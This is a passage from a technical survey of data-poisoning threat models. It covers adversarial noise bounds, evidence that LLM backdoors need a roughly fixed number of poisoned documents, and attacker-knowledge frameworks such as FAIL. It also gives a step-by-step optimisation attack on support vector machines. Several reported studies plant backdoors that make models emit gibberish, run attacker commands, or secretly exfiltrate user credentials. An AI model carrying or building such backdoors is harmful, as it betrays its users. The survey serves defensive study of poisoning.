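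Under "nasty" noise, the adversary sees the whole sample and chooses which clean items to replace. Kearns and Li mentioned a similar variant, in which the adversary may modify a fixed share of the sample in any way.

An adversary who can choose which examples to replace can do twice as much damage as one who can't. Suppose a learner estimates what fraction of someone's mail is spam, using 1,000 messages of which 500 are spam. The adversary can corrupt 10% of the messages and wants to make spam look rare. The table shows the result under each threat model.

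| Model | Who decides which items to corrupt | What the attacker can react to | Estimated share of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | Chance | Nothing in the sample | About 45% |
| Malicious errors | Chance | Earlier examples and the learner's state | About 45% |
| Nasty noise | The attacker | The whole sample | 40% |

If the 100 messages are picked at random, about 50 are already legitimate, and replacing those with legitimate mail achieves nothing. An adversary who can choose will replace 100 spam messages. A similar gap appears when the task is to learn a rule. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives the best achievable error at corruption rate $\eta$ as $\eta/(1-\eta)$ for malicious errors and $2\eta$ for nasty noise, if the learner must always give the same answer to the same input. At a corruption rate of 10%, these are 11.1% and 20%.

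Real attackers fit different models. A dishonest contractor who labels whatever the platform assigns is close to the malicious-error model, except that they control only the labels. Someone who breaks into a stored dataset can pick which items to overwrite, as the nasty-noise model assumes. The buyer of expired domains falls in between, because they can choose images by their captions, but only from the domains for sale. The nasty-noise model assumes too much power for people who post comments on web pages, since they can add text but cannot remove anyone else's.

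### Why 9.1% corruption rules out a guarantee of 10% error

Kearns and Li proved a limit on how much malicious corruption any learner can tolerate. Suppose someone wants a spam filter that gets fewer than 10% of messages wrong. Two possible rules for what counts as spam, A and B, disagree only about one newsletter, which is spam under A and legitimate under B. Identical copies of this newsletter make up a share $e$ of honest mail. The learner has to work out which rule is true from labelled examples.

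Suppose rule A is true, and the adversary supplies a share $\beta$ of the examples. The other $1-\beta$ are honest, and a share $e$ of those are copies of the newsletter labelled as spam. The adversary spends the whole budget on copies labelled as legitimate. The training data then contains

- a share $(1-\beta)e$ of newsletters labelled as spam, and
- a share $\beta$ of newsletters labelled as legitimate.

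If rule B is true, the adversary does the reverse, and these two shares swap places. The learner cannot tell the two situations apart when the shares are equal:

$$(1-\beta)e = \beta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta = \frac{e}{1+e}$$

For $e = 10\%$, this gives $\beta = 0.1/1.1$, or about 9.1%. Suppose a training set of 1,100 messages has 100 honest newsletters with one label and 100 poisoned ones with the other. Whichever label the filter gives newsletters, it will get 10% of honest mail wrong under one of the two rules. More data does not help, because the balance stays the same. An adversary who can corrupt more of the data can leave some of it honest and produce the same balance. No learner can therefore guarantee an error below 10% when the corruption rate is 9.1% or more. Kearns and Li's proof uses four inputs and separate limits on the two kinds of error, but the adversary balances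 the evidence in the same way.

They also showed that, with enough data, a learner can achieve error $e$ by picking a rule that disagrees with nearly as few examples as possible, as long as the corruption rate is below $e/4$. For a target error of 10%, that limit is 2.5%. Learners that see only positive examples tolerate far less corruption. If the rule is a list of conditions that must all hold, over $n$ yes-or-no features, the limit falls below $e/(n-1)$, which is 0.1% for 101 features and the same target error.

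Random mistakes are much less harmful than malicious ones. If 40% of the newsletters are mislabeled at random, the other 60% still have the right label, and a learner with enough data will find the majority. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that many efficient algorithms can reach any accuracy at any rate of random label noise below 50%. Under malicious or nasty noise, the lowest achievable error is roughly the noise rate.

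The 9.1% limit assumes that the filter always treats identical messages alike. A filter that tossed a coin for each copy of the newsletter would get only 5% of honest mail wrong on average, whichever rule was true. Blanc proved that randomised predictions of this kind halve the best achievable error under malicious noise, to $\frac{1}{2}\,\eta/(1-\eta)$. By that formula, an average error of 10% is achievable up to a corruption rate of about 16.7%.

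By the same argument, this adversary has to match every honest copy of the newsletter with a poisoned one to create a tie, which takes $en$ items when there are $n$ honest examples. That is 100,000 items if the newsletter makes up 10% of a million messages, but only one if there is a single honest copy. The number depends on how much honest data covers the input the attacker is targeting, and someone planting a backdoor can choose a trigger that almost nobody else writes. More clean data would then include almost nothing that contradicts the poison. This suggests that a backdoor should take a fixed number of items rather than a fixed share of the data, though the argument doesn't give that number, because real models usually need more than one example to learn something.

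### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Early work on poisoning language models usually stated the attacker's limit as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let the attacker control 0.1% of the data used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They planted several kinds of backdoor in models of up to 7 billion parameters. But as Souly and colleagues pointed out, Zhang's team trained every size of model on the same amount of text, so 0.1% was always the same number of documents. The experiment therefore could not show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents mattered.

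Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, because developers normally train larger models on more text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Three runs of each combination produced 72 models.

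The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The attack was no weaker on the largest model, where they made up 0.00016% of the standard dataset, than on the smallest, where they made up 0.0035%.

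The same pattern appeared with another behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. The researchers continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of their share. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch languages more than 80% of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

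The number of poisoned examples needed stays the same regardless of the amount of clean data, but other choices by the developer change it. When the researchers raised the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) 16-fold, the number needed for the language switch fell from 90 to 20. Putting many poisoned examples in the same batch raised the number, perhaps because the model needs several updates in a row to learn the behaviour. In another fine-tuning experiment, putting all the poisoned examples at the beginning mostly failed, because the clean training that followed removed the backdoor.

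These experiments tested simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, in models with up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The AI company Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the study, said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers also put the documents directly into the training data, so their figure leaves out the inclusion probability.

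The largest gap is that the gibberish models did not go through later safety training. A small test with the German backdoor suggests that such training could help. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. About 100 examples cut the attack's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a gibberish backdoor survived later training, but backdoors meant to unlock harmful answers mostly did not.

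Counting documents is also imprecise because their length can vary. Anthropic noted that an attacker who could get one page into the training data could make that page longer. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so matching their total token count with 50-token comments would take 8,400 comments. The study varied the number of documents but not their length, so a budget for text should specify both.

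### Tests of the finding in 2026

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tested the finding on a more harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to act as a software agent that does what the user asks. When the system date is in 2026, it also sends the user's credentials to the attacker, without mentioning this in its reply. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

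No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when almost half of the data was poisoned, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend as the poisoned share increased. This supports Souly and colleagues' claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the earlier fine-tuning experiments. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs with identical data had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

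*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker who can poison only pretraining needs many more poisoned documents. The attack was meant to produce an agent that runs a command of the attacker's choosing when a trigger appears. After pretraining on poisoned text, each model went through three stages of clean training that turned it into an agent. It then had 32 attempts at each prompt, and a prompt counted as a success if the model ran the attacker's command at least once. With 250 poisoned documents, no model of any of the three sizes ever ran the command. With 50,000 documents and a rare trigger, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

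This is strong evidence against treating 250 as a universal figure. It does not show whether this harder behaviour requires a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data, because the three results for 50,000 documents follow no trend and each comes from a single run. It also does not show how much of the increase in documents needed is due to the harder behaviour and how much to the clean training, since Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor straight after pretraining. The attack did succeed with more poisoned documents (roughly 500,000, or 0.1% of the pretraining data) and a different trigger, one that occurs naturally in some users' requests. The largest model then ran the command on 92.7% of prompts.

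| Study | Behaviour | Stage poisoned | Too few items | Result with more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | 100 | 250 worked at every size |
| Souly and colleagues | Switching to German (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Fine-tuning | Under about 50 | 50 to 90 gave over 80% success |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Secretly sending credentials | Fine-tuning | Under 750 | About 1,000 often worked |
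| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's command | Pretraining, then clean training | 250 | 50,000 gave 0.6% to 20.8% success |

### When a percentage misleads and when it is right

For backdoors like these, a budget stated as a percentage can mislead in two ways. First, it can make an attack on a large model look impractical. In Souly and colleagues' largest dataset, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length they used. An outsider would struggle to plant that many, but 250 were enough for the gibberish backdoor. Second, it can falsely reassure a developer who has collected more data. Doubling the clean data halves the poisoned share but does not remove any of the attacker's documents.

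A percentage is still the right budget when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Halder and colleagues trained language models on data with a varying share $\varepsilon$ of corrupted text and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{perplexity with poison}}{\text{perplexity without}} - 1 \approx C\varepsilon^a$$

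They proved that in standard smooth models of learning the exponent $a$ would generally be 2, so doubling the poisoned share would quadruple the damage. In their language models, the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time, so the law cannot yet predict the damage to a much larger model. But it makes sense that the share matters here, because ordinary language appears throughout the honest data and the poison has to compete with it, as the adversary did with the newsletter.

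A percentage limit also suits an attacker whose access grows with the dataset. A dishonest contractor, for example, labels about the same share of the data however many items the developer sends.

Even for backdoors, the ratio of poisoned to clean data can determine whether the attack stays hidden. Pallakonda and colleagues successfully backdoored 36 models using no more poisoned examples than clean ones, and 31 of them misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests. Of the 27 models they successfully backdoored using more poisoned examples than clean ones, only 7 misbehaved that rarely. An attacker who fine-tunes a model on a small dataset may therefore face both a minimum number of poisoned examples and a maximum share of the dataset that they can make up.

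The choice of unit also affects how one judges a filter that removes poison before training. Removing 95% of poisoned documents would sharply reduce the general damage that Halder and colleagues measured. But if an attacker had planted 5,000 copies of the gibberish backdoor, the filter would leave 250, which could still be enough for the attack to work.

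## Setting what the attacker knows about the learner

An attacker who knows more about the learner can do more damage with the same number of poisoned examples. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, attacked a model that checks code for security flaws. They wanted the model to pass flawed code that contained a trigger. They could poison 21 examples, or 0.1% of the training set. With one type of trigger, poisoning 21 random examples raised the attack's success rate by 3.9 percentage points over an unpoisoned model. The increase was 14 points when they chose the examples using a second model with the same architecture, settings and training data as the target.

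### What there is to know

The learner is a whole procedure, so an attacker may know only some parts of it. The table shows which parts an attacker typically knows for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, and for closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service.

| What there is to know | How an attacker could learn it | Open-weight model | Closed model |
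|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and architecture | Papers, published code, probing a finished model | Public | General type known, details partly secret |
| Settings, such as the learning rate | Technical reports, insiders | Sometimes published | Usually secret |
| Features | Published software, common practice | Public | Easy to guess for text and images, sometimes secret in security products |
| Clean training data | Public sources, the attacker's own contributions, insiders | Occasionally published in full | Exact set secret, much of the raw material public |
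| Filters and defences | Published code, trial and error | Sometimes published | Usually secret |
| Random choices in training | Insiders | Hard to know in advance | Hard to know in advance |

Published weights are useful to an attacker who expects someone to fine-tune the model, because fine-tuning will start from exactly those weights. They can't help anyone poison the original training run, since developers publish them only after it ends.

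Anyone who can query a closed model can learn some of its architecture. To choose each token, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary from $d$ internal numbers, where $d$ is the hidden dimension. If an attacker collects the scores in a table with one row per prompt, every row is a mixture of the same basic patterns. There are at most $d$ of these patterns, so counting them over many prompts reveals $d$. Early versions of this attack relied on an option that let users adjust the scores of particular tokens, which most providers later restricted. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, needed only the probability of the token the model chose. They sampled repeatedly from strange prompts until the same tokens had come up under many of them. They also used response times to estimate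 the model's depth and size.

Across 32 open models, estimates of $d$ were off by 23% on average. Given an accurate $d$, estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% for models with more than 3 billion parameters. The attack needs over 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, which would cost more than $200,000 at $1 per million tokens. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) gets a signal of a model's size from only the text it generates, by measuring how well it completes sentences from widely circulated works.

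Knowing a model's size probably helps a poisoner less than knowing its training settings, which neither method reveals. The learning rate, for example, strongly affected how many poisoned examples Souly and colleagues needed. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) report in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that many poisoning papers nevertheless assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. Knowing the procedure lets the attacker test the attack before launching it.

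Features are the measurements a learner takes from each item, such as the word counts in an e-mail. Huang and colleagues thought developers might keep unusual features secret, but warned that many features are standard for their task and that attackers can often approximate the rest. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) noted in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* that makers of malware detectors tend to hide their features rather than their algorithms. A detector might combine features that anyone can observe, such as a program's system calls, with undisclosed ones, such as a reputation score. Attackers have less to guess with image and language models, because these work directly from pixels or tokens.

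Attackers can know more or less about the training data. In Huang and colleagues' attacks on a spam filter, an attacker who knew only the victim's language could send e-mails containing an entire dictionary. One who knew which words were common in e-mail could do at least as much damage with a shorter list, and one who could guess the words in a particular message could get that message blocked. For language models, anyone can download Common Crawl and see roughly what a closed developer's pretraining data looks like, but not which pages the developer kept. Outsiders have less access to contractors' labels and users' conversations. Researchers call an attacker data-aware if the attacker sees the clean training set before choosing the poison, and data-oblivious if the attacker knows at most the distribution that set comes from.

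The filters for open datasets such as Dolma 3 are public, so Graf and colleagues could test their poisoned comments on them, but this knowledge did little to help the comments survive filtering. An attacker could learn about a closed developer's filters by planting harmless but distinctive text on many pages and later checking whether the model reproduces it.

Training also involves random choices, such as a new model's starting weights and the order of the data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* in effect assumes that the attacker knows these too, because the attacker knows every parameter at every step and the batches stay in the same order after poisoning. An outsider could hardly know this before training starts. Whether that protects the developer depends on how much the random choices affect the trained model. Huang and colleagues pointed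 out that many random starting points may lead to the same model, in which case keeping them secret would not help. But Pallakonda and colleagues' results varied widely between runs on identical data, which suggests that an attacker with barely enough poison cannot rely on success.

### Which secrets a defence can rely on

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a system should remain secure even if an enemy learns everything about it except a key. *Sitatapatra* (2019), which builds secret keys into image-recognition networks, describes this principle as designing a system to withstand capture. Replacing a leaked key is much easier than replacing a whole design.

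Huang and colleagues applied the principle to each part of the learner. They advised designers to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, as cryptographers do with encryption methods. The algorithms in their own two case studies were already public. They thought the training data could more plausibly be kept secret, because many organisations already protect their users' data for other reasons. They still advised designers to consider what an attacker could learn as an insider or by sending data to the system.

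They warned that an "omnipotent" attacker can make a threat model "overly pessimistic", but they included a nearly all-knowing one in their study of network traffic to find the limits of the attack. This attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, which they acknowledged nobody could know.

Machine learning has no obvious equivalent of a cryptographic key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which deals with attacks on trained models, proposed two tests for any secret that a defence relies on. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and attackers must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each prediction pass both tests. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can work it out by subtracting the expected output from the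 observed one.

By these tests, training data makes a poor key. A developer whose dataset leaks cannot easily collect a different one of the same quality, and language models sometimes reproduce text they were trained on. An attacker who extracts this text is too late to poison the same model, but could use it to attack a successor trained on similar data. The random seed for a training run is a better key, because the developer can easily replace it and an attacker cannot infer it by querying a model that has not been trained yet. Keeping the data private may still hinder real attackers, but a developer should not claim that a defence works if it would fail once the data leaked.

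### Perfect and limited knowledge

Battista Biggio and colleagues developed a notation for what an attacker knows. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, on which Biggio was a co-author, write it as

$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{M}, w)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ the features, $\mathcal{M}$ the learning algorithm, including the quantity it minimises, and $w$ the trained parameters. A perfect-knowledge attacker, also called a full-knowledge or white-box attacker, has all four. A limited-knowledge attacker lacks at least one and uses a surrogate, which is a stand-in dataset or model. A hat marks each substitute, so $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{M}, \hat{w})$ describes an attacker who knows the features and algorithm but has to collect similar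 data and estimate the parameters from it.

The same label can mean different things even within this convention. Later in 2017, Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* redefined the "surrogate learner" attacker as someone who lacks the training data as well as the algorithm, although both had co-written the earlier paper.

| Setting | Training data | Features | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | Known | Known | Known |
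| Surrogate data | Substitute | Known | Known |
| Surrogate learner, in Muñoz-González and colleagues | Known | Known | Substitute |
| Surrogate learner, in Biggio and Roli | Substitute | Known | Substitute |
| "Zero knowledge", in Biggio and Roli | Substitute | Partly known | Substitute |

Biggio and Roli argued that an attacker always knows something about the target system. Anyone attacking a system that tells animals apart knows that its training data contains pictures of animals. An attacker also needs some idea of which features the system uses in order to affect its decisions. For example, adding code that never runs will not affect a malware detector that judges programs by running them.

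Researchers use the perfect-knowledge setting to estimate the most damage an attacker could do. The estimate can still be too low, because an attacker who knows everything may still use a poor attack. Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that the best poison can be too hard to compute even when the attacker knows the algorithm, in which case the attacker has to prepare the poison on a simpler surrogate. The notation also does not separately represent filters, defences or random choices, so researchers can claim perfect knowledge without making clear whether the attacker knows about them.

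### The FAIL model and its questions

Suciu and colleagues wanted a more precise description than "white-box" or "black-box". They pointed to two earlier papers with supposedly black-box attackers, one of whom knew all the features while the other had only the raw data. Their FAIL model describes an attacker along four dimensions:

- **Features:** which features the attacker can read.
- **Algorithm:** which learning algorithm the attacker uses to prepare the poison, and how it compares with the victim's.
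- **Instances:** which labelled training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change.

Gaps in knowledge of the features, the algorithm or the training examples make the attacker misjudge what the poison will do. For example, an attacker who has only some of the training examples may place poison in a region that looks empty but holds many honest examples in the victim's full dataset. Leverage is what the attacker can change, which may differ from what they can read. Suciu and colleagues studied a system that predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, partly from tweets. An attacker can post tweets but may be unable to edit the vulnerability databases that supply other features. Posting tweets to change how often certain words appear also changes the number of tweets, which is another feature.

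The first four rows of this checklist adapt their questions. The other three cover things that FAIL does not treat as separate dimensions.

| Dimension | Questions to answer |
|---|---|
| Features | Which features could the developer keep secret? Can the attacker see their exact values? |
| Algorithm | Does the attacker know the type of model, the training procedure and settings, and any starting weights? |
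| Instances | Does the attacker have all, some or none of the training set? Is that enough to train a good surrogate? |
| Leverage | Which parts of an item can the attacker change, including its label? What else changes as a result? |
| Filters and defences | Which ones does the attacker know about, and do they know the exact thresholds? |
| Random choices | Does the attacker know the starting weights or data order? If not, does the attack work across repeated runs? |
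| Timing | Does the attacker learn each of these before choosing the poison? |

For each dimension, Suciu and colleagues also ask whether a paper states a limit on the attacker and whether it tests the attack under that limit. They applied these questions to a well-known attack on finished models and found that it required complete knowledge of the model but did not need the training data. The paper describing that attack did not mention what the attacker knew about the features, so they counted that as an implicit assumption.

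Suciu and colleagues ask whether a defence hides something from the attacker or makes the attack harder in some other way. RONI, a defence against poisoning, rejects training items that noticeably reduce accuracy. Its designers assumed the training set was secret, but they had not tested RONI against attackers who knew enough about everything else. Suciu and colleagues' own attack, StingRay, got past it.

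### "Black-box" attackers with the whole dataset

Recent papers still use "black-box" for attackers who know a great deal. The attacker in *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) knows nothing about the victim's architecture, optimiser or training procedure, but has the entire clean training set and can change labels. The attack depends on this access because it uses a public image model to sort all the images outside the target class into as many groups as the budget allows, then poisons the most typical image in each. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it picks 20 of the 50,000 training images. In FAIL's terms, this attacker has little knowledge of the algorithm but complete knowledge of the instances.

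These assumptions suit someone who downloads a public dataset and republishes an altered copy, but not someone who can only add a few images to a web crawl. *CBV* (2026), which presents an attack on models that process both images and text, specifies that its "black-box" attacker builds the poisoned dataset and publishes it for others to download. This attacker therefore knows every item the attack supplies.

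Lee and colleagues use "black-box" even more loosely. Their black-box attacker differs from the white-box one in only one respect at a time: the architecture, the training settings or the amount of training data. So an attacker with the wrong architecture can still have all of the victim's training data. Biggio and Roli would class most such attackers as limited-knowledge, or "gray-box".

A paper's experiments can also give the attacker more knowledge than its threat model does. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) defines a black-box attacker as one with no direct knowledge of the victim's task, model or data. But its experimental setup describes the black-box case only as a mismatch between the attacker's architecture and the victim's. High success rates in that test are weak evidence about an attacker who doesn't know the task or the data.

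In *DSA*, Wang, Li and Wong (2026) assume the attacker has no access to the victim's architecture, though they do not call this attacker black-box. But their method trains a trigger generator on the clean training set, guided by the attacker's own classifier. On two of the four datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs, that classifier had the same architecture as the victim's. When they used smaller classifiers on CIFAR-10, the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time without a defence. After the victim's model was fine-tuned on clean data as a defence, the success rate was about 79% with the largest of these classifiers and 13% with the smallest.

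*Checkerboard* states more clearly what its attacker knows at each step. The attacker designs the trigger knowing only that the victim classifies natural images, without seeing any training data or training a surrogate model. They then get every image in the target class, but none from the other classes, and add the trigger to a random selection of them. Hiding the training data would therefore not stop the attacker from designing the trigger, but they would still need images from the target class to poison.

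## How an attacker uses full knowledge of the learner

Before planting a batch of poisoned data, an attacker who knows the learner can keep adjusting it to do as much damage as possible. How much this helps the attacker depends on the learner, and the effect is easiest to see with a very simple one.

### Poisoning a filtered average

Suppose the learner only estimates an average. It receives 90 clean values, which all lie close to 0 and average exactly 0, and 10 values from an attacker who wants to raise the average. Before averaging, the learner drops any value further than 3 from 0.

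| What the attacker believes | Where they put the ten values | What the filter does | Resulting average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is 3 (correct) | 3 | Keeps all ten | 30/100 = 0.3 |
| The limit is 5 | 5 | Drops all ten | 0 |
| The limit is unknown, so play safe | 2 | Keeps all ten | 20/100 = 0.2 |

No attacker with ten values can push the average above 0.3. If $k$ of the ten get through the filter, each is at most 3, so the average is at most $3k/(90+k)$. This bound rises with $k$ and reaches its largest value, 30/100, at $k=10$. The bound holds whatever the attacker knows, even if the attacker guesses the filter's limit by luck. It is a simple certificate, a mathematical guarantee about the most harm an attack can do.

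The guarantee depends on the filter's limits being fixed in advance. Many filters calculate their limits from the data, including the poison. Suppose this one dropped any value more than 3 away from the average of all 100 values. The attacker could then submit nine values of 13 and one of 883. The 100 values would average 10, so the filter would keep only those between 7 and 13. It would drop the 883 and all 90 clean values, and the learner would report an average of 13. With larger numbers, the attacker could get any answer they liked. To plan this, they would need to know the filter's rule and the number and average of the clean values.

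### The two-level problem

For most learners, finding the best poison means solving one optimisation problem that contains another:

$$\max_{D_p \in \Phi} \; A(V, \hat w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat w \in \arg\min_{w} \; \mathcal{L}(D_0 \cup D_p,\, w)$$

Researchers call this attack a bilevel problem. In the outer problem, the attacker picks the poison, and the inner problem is the learner's ordinary training. The attacker needs a different piece of knowledge for each term in the problem.

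| Term | Meaning | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| $D_p$ | The poison | Nothing, because the attacker chooses it |
| $\Phi$ | The sets of poison the attacker is able to plant | Their own access and budget, and how the learner turns items into features |
| $D_0$ | The clean training data | The training data, or a surrogate for it |
| $\mathcal{L}$ | What the learner minimises in training | The algorithm, its settings and any filter |
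| $\hat w$ | The parameters that training produces | Everything in the two rows above, and sometimes the random choices in training |
| $V$ | The examples on which the attacker measures success | The inputs to attack, or data similar to what the model will meet in use |
| $A$ | The attacker's objective, such as the model's error on $V$ | Their own goal |

In the averaging example, $w$ is the estimate, $\mathcal{L}$ is the sum of squared distances from $w$ to the values that pass the filter, and $A$ is the estimate itself.

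*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) connects data poisoning to Stackelberg games, in which a leader moves first and anticipates how a follower will respond. The attacker is the leader, and the follower is a training procedure that always responds predictably.

An attacker who leaves the filter out of the inner problem optimizes against a learner that doesn't filter its data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, include the filter by having the learner train on $(D_0 \cup D_p) \cap F_\beta$, where $F_\beta$ is the set of points that pass the filter and $\beta$ is the filter's settings. The learner calculates $\beta$ from the clean data $D_0$ and the poisoned data $D_p$ together. None of the earlier attacks they tested got past the filters in their experiments.

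### Poisoning a support vector machine

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how to attack a popular kind of classifier this way. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary chosen to leave a wide margin on either side. A training point inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary incurs a penalty called the hinge loss. Points beyond the margin on the correct side do not affect the boundary.

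The attacker adds one point, $x_c$, with a label of their choice. They also draw $m$ validation examples from the same source as the training data, and try to maximise the hinge loss on those:

$$L(x_c) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\bigr)$$

Here $x_k$ is a validation example, $y_k$ is its correct label ($+1$ or $-1$), and $f_{x_c}$ is the score from a machine trained on data that included the poison. The score is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other.

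The difficulty is to predict how the boundary will shift when $x_c$ moves. Once training has finished, the points exactly on the edge of the margin satisfy a known set of equations. If $x_c$ moves by a tiny amount, and no point joins or leaves that group, the equations must still hold. Differentiating them gives a set of linear equations for the shift in the boundary, which a computer can solve quickly. The attack then goes as follows:

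1. Copy an example from the class under attack and give it the other class's label.
2. Train the machine with this point included.
3. Calculate the direction in which moving the point would increase $L$ fastest.
4. Move the point a small step that way and update the machine.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until $L$ hardly increases.

Biggio and his co-authors tested this on a classifier trained with 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. In the example runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. Much of the damage came from the optimisation, since the mislabelled image they started with did considerably less harm before they adjusted it. Averaged over many runs, the error rate rose steadily as they added more poisoned images, though individual results varied a lot.

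The attacker knows the algorithm and the training data. Biggio and colleagues called knowledge of the training data "generally, an unrealistic assumption", but defended it because a real attacker could use a surrogate dataset from the same source, and because the assumption allows a worst-case analysis of what an attacker can do.

The second defence is only partly right. The loss $L$ has many separate peaks, and the method climbs whichever one is near its starting point. It also chooses multiple points one at a time instead of together. The results therefore show only that the worst case is at least this bad. In other respects, the attacker is stronger than most real ones, because they control the labels and can create an item with exactly the features they calculated, which is easy for an image but may be hard for an e-mail.

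### Changing the data as little as possible

Attackers may also want to keep their changes small to avoid notice. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, gave a more general form of the problem that includes this and allows the attacker to edit existing data:

$$\min_{D \in \mathbb{D}} \; R(\hat w_D) + E(D, D_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat w_D \in \arg\min_{w} \mathcal{L}(D, w)$$

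$D_0$ is the original training set, $D$ is the altered one, and $\mathbb{D}$ contains every dataset the attacker can produce. The risk $R$ is low when the trained model $\hat w_D$ does what the attacker wants. The effort $E$ measures how much the attacker has changed the data. Mei and Zhu assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm completely, which they called a strong assumption.

One example is a record of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the data falls by about 0.1 days a year, a sign of warming. The attacker wants to edit the record so that the fitted line no longer falls. Because fitting a straight line has an exact formula, the attacker can find the best attack exactly, but which edits are best depends on how effort is measured.

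If effort is measured by the sum of the squared changes, the best attack spreads the changes over the whole record. Here, it makes the dates in the early years earlier and those in the later years later, by at most 5 days each. If effort is measured by the sum of the sizes of the changes, the best attack moves only one date, at one end of the record, by about 172 days. The second attack makes a smaller total change (172 days instead of 255), but anyone who looked at the record would notice it.

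Most learners have no such formula. For support vector machines and logistic regression, a method that predicts the probability of each class, Mei and Zhu replaced training with the equations that a fully trained model satisfies, then improved the attack step by step. In one test, they wanted a spam filter to ignore the word "credit". Setting the word's frequency to zero in every training e-mail took an effort of 390 on their scale, while their method achieved the same result with 232. The method needs a learner whose training problem is convex, meaning that training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. It also needs changes that the attacker can make gradually, so it can adjust a word's frequency but cannot choose which labels to flip.

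### Why full knowledge does not give the best attack

Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. According to *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019), they remain NP-hard even when the outer objective is linear and the inner one is quadratic.

The difficulty also arises in practice with small models. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) studied an attacker who knows everything about a logistic regression model and can add 5% to 20% to its training data. The eight datasets had at most about 1,400 training examples each. Harmful attacks were easy to find. A search from five random starting points usually took less than a second, and adding 5% poison lowered average accuracy by 1 to 26 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

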